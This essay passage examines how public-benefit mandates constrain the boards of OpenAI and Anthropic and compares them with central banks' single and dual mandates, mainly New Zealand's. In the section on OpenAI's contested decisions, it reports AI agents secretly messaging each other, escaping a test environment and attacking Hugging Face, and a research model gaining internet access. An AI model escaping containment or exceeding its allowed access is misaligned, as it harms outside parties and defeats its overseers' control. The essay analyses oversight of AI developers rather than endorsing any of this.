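No Delaware court has yet ruled on a board that neglected its public benefit. Cook thought it conceivable that directors who "utterly failed to attempt to" balance had acted in bad faith. But he noted that section 365(c) seems to prevent shareholders from collecting damages on that basis unless there was a conflict of interest. MPower's directors had not relied on section 365(c), so he did not decide the question.

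Section 365(c) addresses directors' liability for damages and whether the company can cover their costs. It does not mention injunctions, which are court orders to do something or to stop. A shareholder who could show that directors had never looked at a failed safety test might therefore ask a judge to halt the release, which would help the public far more than damages paid to the company. This approach is untested, though, and the shareholder would first have to get past the safe harbour.

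Even if later judges adopt "PBC" enhanced scrutiny, it may not apply to the decisions that matter most for AI safety, because Cook raised it only for changes of control. Releasing even a dangerous model is an ordinary business decision, so a judge would probably review it under the more lenient business judgment rule. Cook's discussion of Revlon was also unnecessary to the result, and the Delaware Supreme Court could disagree with it.

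Somebody would also have to sue, and the statute relies on shareholders to do it. Shareholders tend to profit from an early release, so the most likely plaintiffs are perhaps campaigners, or funds with investments across the economy that an AI accident could damage. However, OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general gives a public official a role in enforcement, and Anthropic's trust can replace directors without going to court.

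Anyone suing an AI company over an unsafe model would need a faster ruling than MPower's shareholders got. Those shareholders sued on 6 August 2025 and asked the judge to speed up the case. He refused on 21 August and ruled almost a year after they had sued. An AI company would probably have replaced the unsafe model with a newer one by then.

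## What OpenAI's and Anthropic's boards have done when safety and profit conflicted

No court has yet judged how an AI company balanced safety against profit, so the best evidence about these mandates is what the companies have done. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. OpenAI has agreed to limit what its directors may consider when they decide safety questions, while Anthropic lets its directors balance every interest and gives a trust a say in choosing them.

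### How OpenAI got its present structure

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, and its founding certificate stated that it was "not organized for the private gain of any person" (Latsonas, 2026, *The Punctilio of Humanity*). Sam Altman told an interviewer in 2017 that OpenAI never wanted to make decisions to benefit shareholders. By 2019 OpenAI could not raise enough money as a charity, so it set up a for-profit arm, capped investors' returns and left the nonprofit in control.

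OpenAI's nonprofit board used its strongest power in November 2023, when it briefly removed Altman as chief executive for not being "consistently candid" with it, as Stokel-Walker recounts. The board had a clear legal right to do this, but it could not run the company without the employees and investors who wanted him back.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. *Not For Private Gain* describes the plan as an ordinary public benefit corporation alongside a separate charity with no explicit role in AI safety. The attorneys general of California and Delaware pressed OpenAI to change the plan. Under the restructuring of October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove every director of the company. The foundation owns 26% of the shares, Microsoft owns about 27%, and current and former employees and other investors own the rest.

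Delaware's attorney general could intervene because state law makes her the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Anthropic has never been a charity, so the public has no such representative there.

### What OpenAI's directors may weigh

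The two states' conditions are nearly the same. On safety and security issues, both states require the company's directors to consider only the mission, and not the interests of shareholders or "any other interest", in the wording agreed with the California Attorney General. On all other issues, the directors balance interests as usual.

Much therefore depends on what counts as a safety issue. Releasing a model that has failed a safety test surely does. It is less clear whether the rule covers decisions about how many engineers monitor models, or a price cut that would put a risky model in many more hands. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets the phrase. If managers class a decision as commercial, profit becomes a consideration again.

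Outsiders can hardly detect a breach of the rule because it restricts directors' reasons more than their decisions. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain checked OpenAI against each condition and rated it "potentially noncompliant" with this one. It based the rating on security incidents at the company because it had no evidence of what directors had discussed.

The foundation also has a financial interest in OpenAI, with a stake worth close to $200 billion in September 2026. If delaying a release lowered OpenAI's value by 1%, the foundation would lose about $2 billion, twice the minimum it said in March it would spend on grants over the following year. Its directors might come to think that a profitable release serves humanity by paying for medical research. A literal reading of the agreement rules out this reasoning too, because the foundation is itself a stockholder. Anthropic's trustees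 don't have this incentive, since their trust gains nothing when the company's shares rise.

### The safety committee's veto

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release, according to Stokel-Walker. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can overrule that decision and halt the release. California required OpenAI to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

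The committee can use its veto effectively only if it knows about a problem. Its chair, Zico Kolter, can attend the company's board meetings and receives whatever safety information the board receives. If managers don't report a problem to the board, this right doesn't help him learn of it. The committee may have wider rights under its contract or the 2024 resolution that set out its powers, but OpenAI had published neither by September 2026.

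Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are all part-time directors, has its own staff. The foundation could probably get it staff, because the company must provide the people and resources the foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. But Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in 2026 that the foundation is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

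The attorneys general are the next check on OpenAI. Members of one of the foundation's committees must be available to meet California's office twice a year, and senior company staff every quarter. The foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or of mission, and it must pay for any experts the state hires to examine such a change. The agreement does not require it to pay for experts to examine a decision about a model, even after a failed safety test.

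### The same people on two boards

Eleven people sit on the OpenAI Foundation's board, and nine of them also sit on the company's. If the foundation's board voted on whether to remove company directors for putting profit before safety, most of those voting would be judging themselves or their colleagues. The state agreements accept this overlap. They required only that, within a year, two foundation directors not sit on the company's board, and that the others take annual training on their separate duties. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training.

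Several directors also have business ties to OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a review of the agreement's first year, also cites OpenAI's $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo hold shares. The review was written by open critics of the company, who told California's attorney general in May 2026 that the board structure lacked sufficient safeguards. Such ties could matter in court, because Delaware's safe harbour protects only disinterested directors. But the critics do not show that any of these ties changed a decision about safety.

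Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the OpenAI foundation's board on 9 September 2026 as its second director who does not also sit on the company's board. He serves on the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three years. He called these figures subjective. He also wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk acceptable, and that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

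The *OpenAI Report Card* calls the appointment the bare minimum, made about six weeks before the deadline and during an uproar over OpenAI's safety. That is fair as far as board votes go, since two directors out of eleven cannot outvote the other nine. But the committee that can halt a release now has a member who has publicly said the danger is close, and that could matter more than the number of votes on the full board. Christiano asked outsiders to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which is difficult while the committee's contract and most of its decisions are secret.

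### Who chooses Anthropic's directors

Anthropic's directors have no separate rule for safety, so when a model fails a test, they may consider how much a delay would cost. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a special share called Class T, is supposed to protect safety. According to the company's October 2026 prospectus, directors elected through this share make up a majority of the board.

The trust's majority depends on a seat it does not fully control. According to Ortutay, the trust elects three of the seven directors by itself, and other shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. Stokel-Walker counts this seat as the trust's, which gives it four of the seven.

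Anthropic's founders control the three board seats that shareholders elect. A single Class F share gives them 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out that selling more shares to the public does not dilute this percentage. If most of the remaining founders cannot agree on a vote, the Class F votes generally follow those of ordinary shareholders. A split among the founders could therefore let investors choose those three directors.

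Suppose the trustees want Anthropic to hold back a model that has failed a safety test, and the founders want to release it. The trustees cannot order a delay because, according to the prospectus, they have no authority over daily management or strategy. They could replace their own three directors with people who would vote to wait. If the shareholders' three directors voted to release, the seventh director would decide. The founders could not have put an ally in that seat without the trust's nomination, and the trustees could not remove the director without the committee's consent, so neither side could be sure of winning.

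*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer, describes the board shortly before the listing, when the trust was entitled to elect four of the seven directors outright. One of the four had resigned in May, and by 7 October the trust had not replaced him. That left three directors elected by the trust and three others, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the right to break ties. The trust therefore went more than four months without the majority it was entitled to. The trustees may have been waiting for the listing to change the board, but they could have filled the seat.

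Much also depends on who the trustees are, because they serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, and outsiders cannot ordinarily vote them out. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and noted that the founders had helped choose the first trustees. Recent additions are Ben Bernanke and the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs, whose appointment Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. When Bernanke joined, Anthropic stressed his value in anticipating how AI would affect workers and economies. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. It may be better suited to noticing a dishonest executive than to questioning a technical safety case.

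### Who can overrule the trust

In their 2023 article for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, Anthropic's lawyers described two ways to amend the trust besides the "kill switch," which lets a large enough majority of investors act alone. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders or, until the trustees had the power to elect most of the board, with the directors.

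The prospectus introduced the founders' special share and Class E shares, which go to other employees and carry votes on only a few matters. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. In 2023 OpenAI's employees defeated their board by threatening to leave, and Anthropic's employees appear to have a formal way to help do something similar. Many of them own ordinary shares, whose price could fall if the trust insisted on a delay. But they may care more about safety than outside investors would, since many people join Anthropic because of its mission.

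Mowshowitz also expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. So for now, safety at Anthropic depends mainly on the founders' judgement, and the trust gains power as they leave. If the most dangerous models arrive within a few years, as Christiano fears, the trust may have the most power only after the most important decisions have been made.

Outsiders have had trouble checking any of this. When loops wrote in October 2026, Anthropic had published neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement that might bind the trust to choose directors in a certain way. loops thought the listing might lead Anthropic to publish them. The prospectus is also unclear about whether managers must defer to the board on releasing a powerful but dangerous model. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement that they do so.

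### Decisions that cost time or money

OpenAI's safety committee has delayed releases. Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had held up models many other times by asking for information. He also said that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain, which is usually critical of OpenAI, counts this in the company's favour. But Kolter gave few details of when or why the committee acted. The committee began work in 2024, so some of the delays may predate the rule that directors consider only the mission.

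In August 2026 OpenAI paused some training and testing after tests suggested that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached "critical" ability in cyberattack, the level at which the company's Preparedness Framework calls for a halt to further development. OpenAI announced new safeguards and restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Not For Private Gain complains that OpenAI was improvising safeguards it had promised in the framework to set out before any model reached that level.

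The group also points to the Frontier Governance Framework, a narrower policy that OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law. OpenAI can face penalties in California for breaking this policy, but it leaves out the company's most demanding promise, to stop development at the critical level. OpenAI could therefore break that promise without incurring those penalties.

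A longer pause followed. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that it had stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Even if executives made the decision, OpenAI's rule against weighing shareholders' money on safety questions would have barred a company director from opposing the pause because of its cost. A director at Anthropic could properly raise that objection.

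Anthropic acted without an incident to prompt it. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making a model pursue what its developers intend). Smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it had better filters against misuse, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make models more capable.

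At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in about $7.8 billion in six weeks. It can keep selling its existing models during a training delay, so it loses only the sales the new model would have added. If those were a tenth of its total sales, a figure chosen only to illustrate, the delay would cost roughly $0.8 billion. The pause on releases could cost more if it lasts, because customers can switch to a rival.

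Anthropic could afford a six-week delay. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion before the listing, and investors then bought about $93.5 billion of shares in the offering that closed on 20 November. But *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing and that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. These obligations would make a six-month delay much harder to manage.

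The decision to delay training went further than the prospectus had suggested. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had interpreted the prospectus as saying that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did, and as "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety". The delay may not improve safety much. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Its main value may be that it gives Anthropic time to improve security and shows that a leading company can wait.

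### Decisions that critics hold against OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain reconstructs the weeks before. In May, staff noticed that AI agents on separate tasks were exchanging messages, but did not understand what this meant. On 27 June, employees investigating suspicious activity linked it to a test of the models' hacking ability and advised that stopping the test "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and within three days OpenAI had repaired the fault and resumed testing. About 700 agents later took part in the attack, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible.

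Nobody has shown that OpenAI continued to save money, and the staff may have misjudged the danger. But pausing would have caused a delay, and whether to continue was clearly a safety question. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the safety committee before the attack. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the investigation, and California's attorney general has opened another. The mission-only rule could have helped only if the question reached someone who was considering the rule.

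OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 is harder to judge because the two sides disagree about what happened. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) reports both accounts. The company said that Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and called this a "breach of trust". The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He said that talking to METR was part of the job. The three feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

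It is not obvious which part of OpenAI's mandate applies to the dismissals. A company may guard information to keep dangerous knowledge from attackers or commercial secrets from rivals. The directors could consider only the first reason if the dismissals were a safety and security issue, but both if they were an ordinary staffing matter. The safety committee had grounds to ask questions because it oversees the company's safety "processes and practices", which could well include how researchers talk to outside evaluators.

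| Decision | Who made it, as far as is known | Who else could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI delays models (by May 2026) | The safety committee requested the delays | The foundation's board, by changing the committee's powers |
| OpenAI resumes hacking tests (July 2026) | Staff | The safety committee, if it knew |
| OpenAI pauses training (September 2026) | The company | Its board, but not because of the cost |
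| OpenAI dismisses three researchers (October 2026) | The company | Its board, and perhaps the safety committee |
| Anthropic delays training and releases (November 2026) | The chief executive announced it | The board, or the trust by replacing directors |

Only the committee's delays clearly began with an overseer.

### Two critical assessments

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the AI industry's power, published *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) on 19 November 2026. It compares OpenAI and Anthropic with Google, a conventional company with no charter duty to the public. All three say they want AI to benefit humanity. Lévesque concludes that they all "move to the beat of the market" and resolve any tension with that aim in favour of money.

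Lévesque's explanation is that advanced AI costs so much that companies must keep satisfying investors, regardless of their charters. Anthropic, for example, made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Lévesque's explanation fits the idea of amoral drift. Including Google, a conventional company, is useful because a mandate that works should make a company behave differently from one without it. There is some sign that the mandates don't do this, since models from Meta, also a conventional company, broke into outsiders' systems much as Anthropic's did.

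But "any" tension is too strong, because OpenAI's committee had already delayed models, and Anthropic announced its training delay eleven days after the report came out. Lévesque could answer that both companies still race to build the most advanced models, and that they lose little from short delays, which help them keep the trust of customers and governments. If so, the companies' structures would matter mostly when the companies have little to lose.

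The *OpenAI Report Card* is harsher, finding that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". It argues that nobody could realistically have expected the company to put its mission first. It also alleges that OpenAI removed safety from its mission statement and dissolved four safety teams, the last just before the Hugging Face attack.

Both accusations need qualifying. Delaware's announcement of the restructuring still described the mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of the technology, and Not For Private Gain found no public change to the mission afterwards, so the critics may be comparing different documents. OpenAI dissolved the four teams over roughly two years, starting before the 2025 agreement existed. The dissolutions may be evidence of the company's priorities, but the earlier ones can't show that the new mandate failed.

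### Why these cases prove little about mandates

Executives seem to have made most of these decisions, but a mandate binds directors. Amodei might have delayed training at a conventional company too, and Delaware law would have let him if he thought the delay protected shareholders. Crediting the mandate would require knowing that he would not have delayed without it, or that the board or the trust pushed him to.

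Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many models its committee should have delayed. Two requests for a formal delay would be a fairly good record if three models deserved one, but a very bad record if twelve did. Kolter's testimony is consistent with both possibilities. The number of requests would be much more informative alongside a list of the models the committee reviewed and the tests each one failed.

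OpenAI was also under other pressures when it paused training in September 2026. The Hugging Face attack was already public, and California was investigating. Lawyers, customers and frightened employees can all make a company cautious, regardless of what its charter requires directors to weigh.

The trust's record is even harder to interpret. If trustees never remove a director, it may be because the directors take safety seriously, because the trustees are too timid to act, or because they know that the founders and employees could overrule them. Outsiders also couldn't distinguish a trust that worked well through private conversations from one that did nothing.

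A mandate matters most when a chief executive wants to go ahead and the overseers want to stop. OpenAI did not resist the committee's delays, according to Kolter, and Anthropic's chief executive announced his company's delay himself. Altman's dismissal in 2023 is still the only open conflict between a board and a chief executive at either company. The board lost, and according to the later review the conflict was not about safety.

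## Central banks with one goal and with two

Open conflicts between an overseer's goals are rare at AI companies, but central banks have to deal with them in public every few years. A central bank sets an interest rate that influences what everyone else pays to borrow. When it raises the rate, households and companies spend less, so prices rise more slowly but some people lose their jobs. Some governments tell their central bank only to keep prices stable, while others also tell it to support employment. Statisticians have measured prices and employment for decades, which makes central banks the most studied case of overseers with one goal or two.

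Central bankers also resemble AI overseers in having great power and little day-to-day supervision. Thirkell-White (2019), in *New Zealand Reserve Bank Reform Phase One*, gives the usual reason for making them independent. A government facing an election is tempted to keep interest rates low, because the boom comes first and the inflation later. Workers and companies learn to expect this and raise wages and prices in advance, so the country gets inflation without a lasting gain in jobs. Officials who don't need votes have less reason to keep rates low.

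Aziz and Smith explain in *Monetary policy objectives* that Kenneth Rogoff and Carl Walsh showed the public can be better off if its central bank dislikes inflation more than the public does, because that offsets politicians' temptation to inflate. A good mandate therefore need not match the public's priorities. By the same logic, if AI companies are always tempted to release models too early, the public might do best with an overseer more cautious than itself.

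### Three mandates in law

A 1977 law gives the US Federal Reserve the goals of "maximum employment, stable prices, and moderate long term interest rates". People usually call this a dual mandate and leave out the third goal, since long-term rates tend to stay moderate when prices are stable. The law sets no order and no weights, so this is a balancing mandate. (The Fed also supervises banks, a job with conflicts of its own.)

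The Bank of England has a ranked mandate. According to *The BoE statutory monetary policy objectives*, a 1998 law makes it responsible for price stability and, "subject to that", for supporting the government's economic policy, including growth and employment.

The European Central Bank's mandate is also ranked, though its second goal is vaguer. Its "primary objective" is price stability, and *Designing a Simple Loss Function for Central Banks*, a summary from the Barcelona School of Economics, notes that the bank has no explicit responsibility for economic activity. Under the EU treaty, it is also meant to support the Union's general economic policies, but only if doing so does not compromise price stability.

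Central banks with one goal and those with two behave more alike than their laws suggest. A bank that strictly ranked low inflation above employment would fight even a tiny rise in inflation, however many jobs were lost. Most instead aim to bring inflation back to target over a couple of years, and they take longer when acting faster would put many people out of work.

### Defending either of two policies

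Economists often describe a central bank's goals with a loss function, a formula for how bad an outcome is:

Loss = (inflation miss)² + λ × (unemployment miss)²

Each miss is the distance in percentage points from the bank's goal. Squaring makes a two-point miss count four times as much as a one-point miss, and makes misses of the same size count equally whether they are above or below the goal. The weight λ is how much unemployment counts compared with inflation.

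Suppose the inflation target is 2% and the lowest unemployment rate the economy can sustain is 4%. Policy A would lead to 3% inflation and 6% unemployment, while policy B would lead to 4% inflation and 4% unemployment.

| | Inflation miss | Unemployment miss | Loss | Loss if λ is 0.5 | Loss if λ is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 1 | 2 | 1 + 4λ | 3 | 5 |
| Policy B | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

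Policy A is better only if 1 + 4λ is less than 4, so λ must be below 0.75. A bank that never states λ can choose A and explain that inflation matters more, or choose B and explain that jobs matter just as much. Neither choice breaches its mandate. B would breach a single mandate for stable prices, a ranked mandate that put prices first, or a threshold mandate that required inflation to stay between 1% and 3%.

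*Designing a simple loss mandate for the Fed* (Nunes, 2015) calls a central bank's freedom to choose its own goals "difficult to justify in a democratic society", unlike its freedom to choose how to reach them. A bank that picks its own λ is partly choosing its own goals.

Writing λ into the law would not remove all of this discretion, because nobody can observe the sustainable unemployment rate. If the bank estimated it at 5% instead of 4%, policies A and B would each miss it by one point, in opposite directions. The losses would then be 1 + λ and 4 + λ, so A would have the lower loss whatever the value of λ. A bank could therefore neglect jobs while claiming to give them a large weight, by changing one disputable estimate.

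Outsiders can still catch a bank that contradicts itself. If it chose A this year, λ must be below 0.75. Suppose that next year it can choose between two policies. One misses the inflation target by three points and the unemployment target by none, and the other misses inflation by one point and unemployment by three. Choosing the first makes sense only if λ is above 0.89. No single weight fits both years' decisions, so the bank would have to explain what had changed. But outsiders can run this check only if they know what the bank expected from the policy it rejected.

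None of this matters when both goals require the same policy. If people spend less, inflation falls and unemployment rises, and a lower interest rate helps with both. A jump in oil prices is harder to handle because it raises inflation and unemployment at the same time. The bank would then have to raise its interest rate to reduce inflation but lower it to reduce unemployment.

### New Zealand changes its mind

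New Zealand comes closest to an experiment, since it added an employment goal and then removed it within five years. In 1989 Parliament gave the Reserve Bank of New Zealand a single goal, stable prices, and made the governor alone responsible for it. Thirkell-White explains that this suited a government that was redesigning the whole public sector around managers with measurable duties, because the governor could be judged by one figure. By the early 1990s the bank had brought inflation under control.

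The single mandate softened over time. The inflation target widened from 0–2% to 0–3% in 1996 and moved to 1–3% in 2002 (Aziz and Smith). From 1999 the governor also had to avoid unnecessary instability in output, interest rates and the exchange rate. The economist Lars Svensson, who reviewed the bank's policy in 2001, found that it already fought inflation more slowly when acting quickly would do too much damage. Comparing policy before and after the later reforms therefore means comparing a loosely applied single goal with two goals.

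In late 2018 Parliament made "supporting maximum sustainable employment" a second, equal goal for the Reserve Bank of New Zealand, and the change took effect in 2019. The same reform replaced the governor as sole decision maker with a committee of four bank staff and three outsiders, so it is hard to tell which of the two changes caused any later change in the bank's behaviour.

The Reserve Bank of New Zealand itself asked for its two goals to be ranked. New Zealand Treasury's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2023) quotes the bank's advice on the committee's instructions, in which the bank argued that a hierarchy would clarify that stable prices are "an important prerequisite to pursuing other objectives". The bank also thought the public did not understand the employment goal well. The finance minister, Grant Robertson, turned the request down in June 2023 and left the two goals largely as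 they were, according to Central Banking's *New Zealand rejects RBNZ’s call for single price-stability goal*.

Critics of dual mandates would not expect an overseer to ask for less discretion, as the bank did. The bank may have wanted its preferred goal to take priority, but its proposal would still have given the public a clearer standard for judging it.

A new government that had promised to remove the employment goal came to power later that year. The Treasury advised against changing the law. It preferred to leave both goals in the Act and issue new instructions that ranked them, partly because frequent changes to the Act might make the bank look less independent. The government changed the law anyway and restored the single goal in December 2023.

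Few people at the Treasury or the Reserve Bank of New Zealand thought repealing the employment goal would alter interest rates. The Treasury reported the bank's view that the dual mandate had "not made a material difference" to its decisions, largely because the two goals are consistent over time. In the bank's *Official Information Act (OIA) request for information* (2025), a letter to a member of the public, officials wrote that removing the goal was also unlikely to have had much effect on policy or jobs. They still looked at the same labour market figures. When the government removed the goal, it also added employment to the things the committee should not destabilise unnecessarily.

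The bank is judging its own conduct here, but in its 2022 review it did not blame the law for the inflation that followed the pandemic. Since the law would have been a convenient excuse, this makes the bank's account somewhat more believable.

### Who or what caused the inflation

In 2020 the Reserve Bank of New Zealand cut its interest rate to 0.25% and bought billions of dollars of government bonds to support the economy. Inflation later reached 7.3%, and unemployment fell to 3.2%. In the bank's 2022 statement, *Monetary policy review*, Governor Adrian Orr acknowledged that the committee's decisions had influenced the result.

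An independent review in September 2026, by Athanasios Orphanides of MIT and former assistant governor David Archer, put part of the blame on the employment goal. *Reserve Bank too slow to lift rates in Covid boom* (1News, 2026) reports that they praised the bank's first response but found that policy took a full year to adjust after the economy had recovered. They thought the dual mandate was one of several factors that had steered the committee away from price stability. *What the Reserve Bank got wrong and right with the Covid-19 response* (Farrar, 2026) lists among the findings that the change in the law added "scope for discretion".

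Michael Reddell, a former Reserve Bank economist, thinks the review never showed this. In his Croaking Cassandra post *Once over fairly lightly*, he points out that through 2020 and the first half of 2021, the bank mostly forecast that inflation would be too low and unemployment too high. Given those forecasts, a committee with only an inflation goal would also have kept interest rates low. On his account, the bank's mistake was in its forecasting, and private forecasters and most other rich countries' central banks made much the same mistake.

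Toby Moore, a former government adviser, argued in the NZ Herald after the repeal that by November 2021 the bank considered employment to be above its sustainable level, so both goals called for higher interest rates. The bank also started raising rates earlier than some central banks with a single goal.

Reddell's argument is stronger, because it shows what the committee would have done with the same forecasts and a different law. It doesn't rule out a smaller effect, since committee members who worry about jobs may respond less urgently when good news contradicts their forecasts, and the forecasts would not reveal that. The bank's own account has also changed. Its 2022 review concluded that the goals "have not been in conflict", but RNZ's *Reserve Bank could have responded quicker to tackle Covid inflation* (2025) describes a later report by the bank in which policymakers struggled to balance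 fighting inflation with supporting employment.

New Zealand's experience is therefore weak evidence about the effect of a second goal when the two goals conflict. If the same policy served both goals for most of the period, the wording of the mandate could rarely have affected decisions.

A better test came in late 2026, when New Zealand's central bank had only its inflation goal. Xinhua's *New Zealand central bank outlines inflation outlook amid uneven recovery* (2026) reports that inflation was above the 2% midpoint, largely because of fuel costs, while unemployment had risen to 5.7%. A bank with two equal goals might have tolerated more inflation. The Labour Party promised to restore the employment goal, but economists in BusinessDesk's *Reserve Bank dual mandate not expected to move interest rate dial* expected this to make little difference. The preliminary count in November's election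 made a change look less likely, according to EconoTimes' *New Zealand Vote May Lower RBNZ Mandate Risk, FXStreet Says* (2026).

### Inflation and jobs under different mandates

Comparing countries doesn't settle the matter either. In 2022 annual consumer price inflation peaked at about 9% in the United States and 7% in New Zealand, where central banks had balancing mandates, and at about 11% in Britain and the euro area, where the mandates ranked stable prices first. It would be a mistake to credit the mandates for this difference, since Reddell notes that gas prices mattered enormously in Europe that year and not at all in New Zealand.

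The University of Essex's *Reassessing the independence of the Bank of England* (2023) examines whether Britain did worse than other rich countries because of the design of its central bank, the bank's decisions or events outside its control. The bank had controlled inflation under the same ranked mandate for most of the previous 25 years, which suggests that the wording of the mandate was not the main cause.

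Australia and New Zealand are a closer comparison. ACTU's *A comparison of labour market and macroeconomic outcomes* (2026), a submission from Australia's trade union federation, argues that the two countries had similar inflation after the pandemic, but that New Zealand's central bank raised interest rates further and the country lost more jobs. The federation estimates that if Australia had followed New Zealand's path, about 145,000 more Australians would be unemployed and 870,000 fewer would have secure full-time jobs.

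The federation was arguing against another rise in Australian interest rates, and New Zealand's government also cut public spending, which would have cost jobs whatever the central bank did. More importantly, New Zealand's central bank did most of its tightening in 2021–23, while employment was still one of its goals. Australia's central bank also has a legal duty to pursue full employment. So the comparison is mostly between two banks that both had to balance goals and did so differently, and neither breached its mandate.

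Economists can avoid some of these problems by working with a model of the economy in which only the mandate changes. *Designing a Simple Loss Function for Central Banks* (Debortoli, Kim and colleagues, 2019) looks for the simple loss function that would leave households best off if a central bank minimised it. That function puts a high weight on economic activity, sometimes higher than on inflation. One reason is that steadying activity also steadies other things that affect households' welfare. This result conflicts with older research, which suggested that a bank that kept inflation steady would steady everything else too, and that an employment goal might do harm.

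In *Designing a Simple Loss Function for the Fed*, an earlier version of the work, Lindé, Kim and colleagues used a well-known model of the US economy. They found that the output gap, the difference between what an economy produces and what it could sustainably produce, should count at least as much as inflation. By a common rule of thumb, one percentage point of unemployment goes with about two points of output. Squaring the two points gives four, so equal weights on inflation and the output gap correspond roughly to a λ of 4 in the unemployment example. Policy A would then have a loss of 17 and policy B a loss of 4, making B clearly better.

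This is a serious argument against a single goal of stable prices, but it supports a mandate that states the relative weight of its goals, which the Fed's doesn't. The calculation assumes the bank will minimise the function it is given. It can't show whether a bank that chose its own weights would choose well, or whether anyone could tell if it chose badly.

### Holding the bankers to account

A country's economic results do not show whether its central bankers have to answer for them. There is less evidence on accountability than on inflation, and most of it comes from New Zealand.

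Ruth Richardson, a former finance minister, argues for one goal because it provides "a clear yardstick" (quoted in Farrar, 2026, *Ruth calls it straight*). Anyone can check whether inflation ended up close to its target. Employment had no such yardstick. The Treasury called full employment a complex concept that "is not easily measurable". Statisticians publish the unemployment rate every quarter, but the hard part is knowing what rate the economy can sustain.

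In *Is it time to reform the Reserve Bank?*, the Auckland economist Hazledine accuses the bank of exploiting this. Hazledine counted 20 ordinary quarterly statements under the dual mandate. In every one, the bank asserted that employment was at, near or above its sustainable level, so it never had to do more for jobs. This is the same trick as the 5% estimate in the earlier example. Unemployment really was very low in 2022, and the bank may have been right in other years too, so the statements don't prove bad faith. But the law gave outsiders no figure they could use to show that the bank was wrong.

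A central bank with a single goal can also make excuses for missing it. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand has to return inflation to 2% "over the medium term", with no deadline, and its governor, Anna Breman, has attributed the latest miss to geopolitical tensions and fuel costs. She is probably right, but a parliament would still need to decide how much of the miss to excuse, and having only one goal does not make that decision easier.

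The bank's published forecasts did more for accountability than the wording of its mandate. Because the bank had published them at the time, Reddell could use them to test the claim that the employment goal had misled the committee. Without them, the bank's defenders and critics could have argued only about its later recollections.

The data for judging the bank were stronger than the reviews of it. The law required a review at least every five years (Chen and Richardson, 2025), but the bank carried out the first one itself, with reports from two outside experts. Nicola Willis, then the opposition's finance spokeswoman, told the NZ Herald that the bank was marking "its own homework". She commissioned the 2026 review after becoming finance minister. Its first stated purpose was to support accountability, yet Reddell points out that it covered only the committee. It left out the bank's board,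 the Treasury and the finance minister, whose job had been to hold the committee to account. The Bank of Canada (2025) also reviewed its own pandemic decisions and had three outside experts assess the result.

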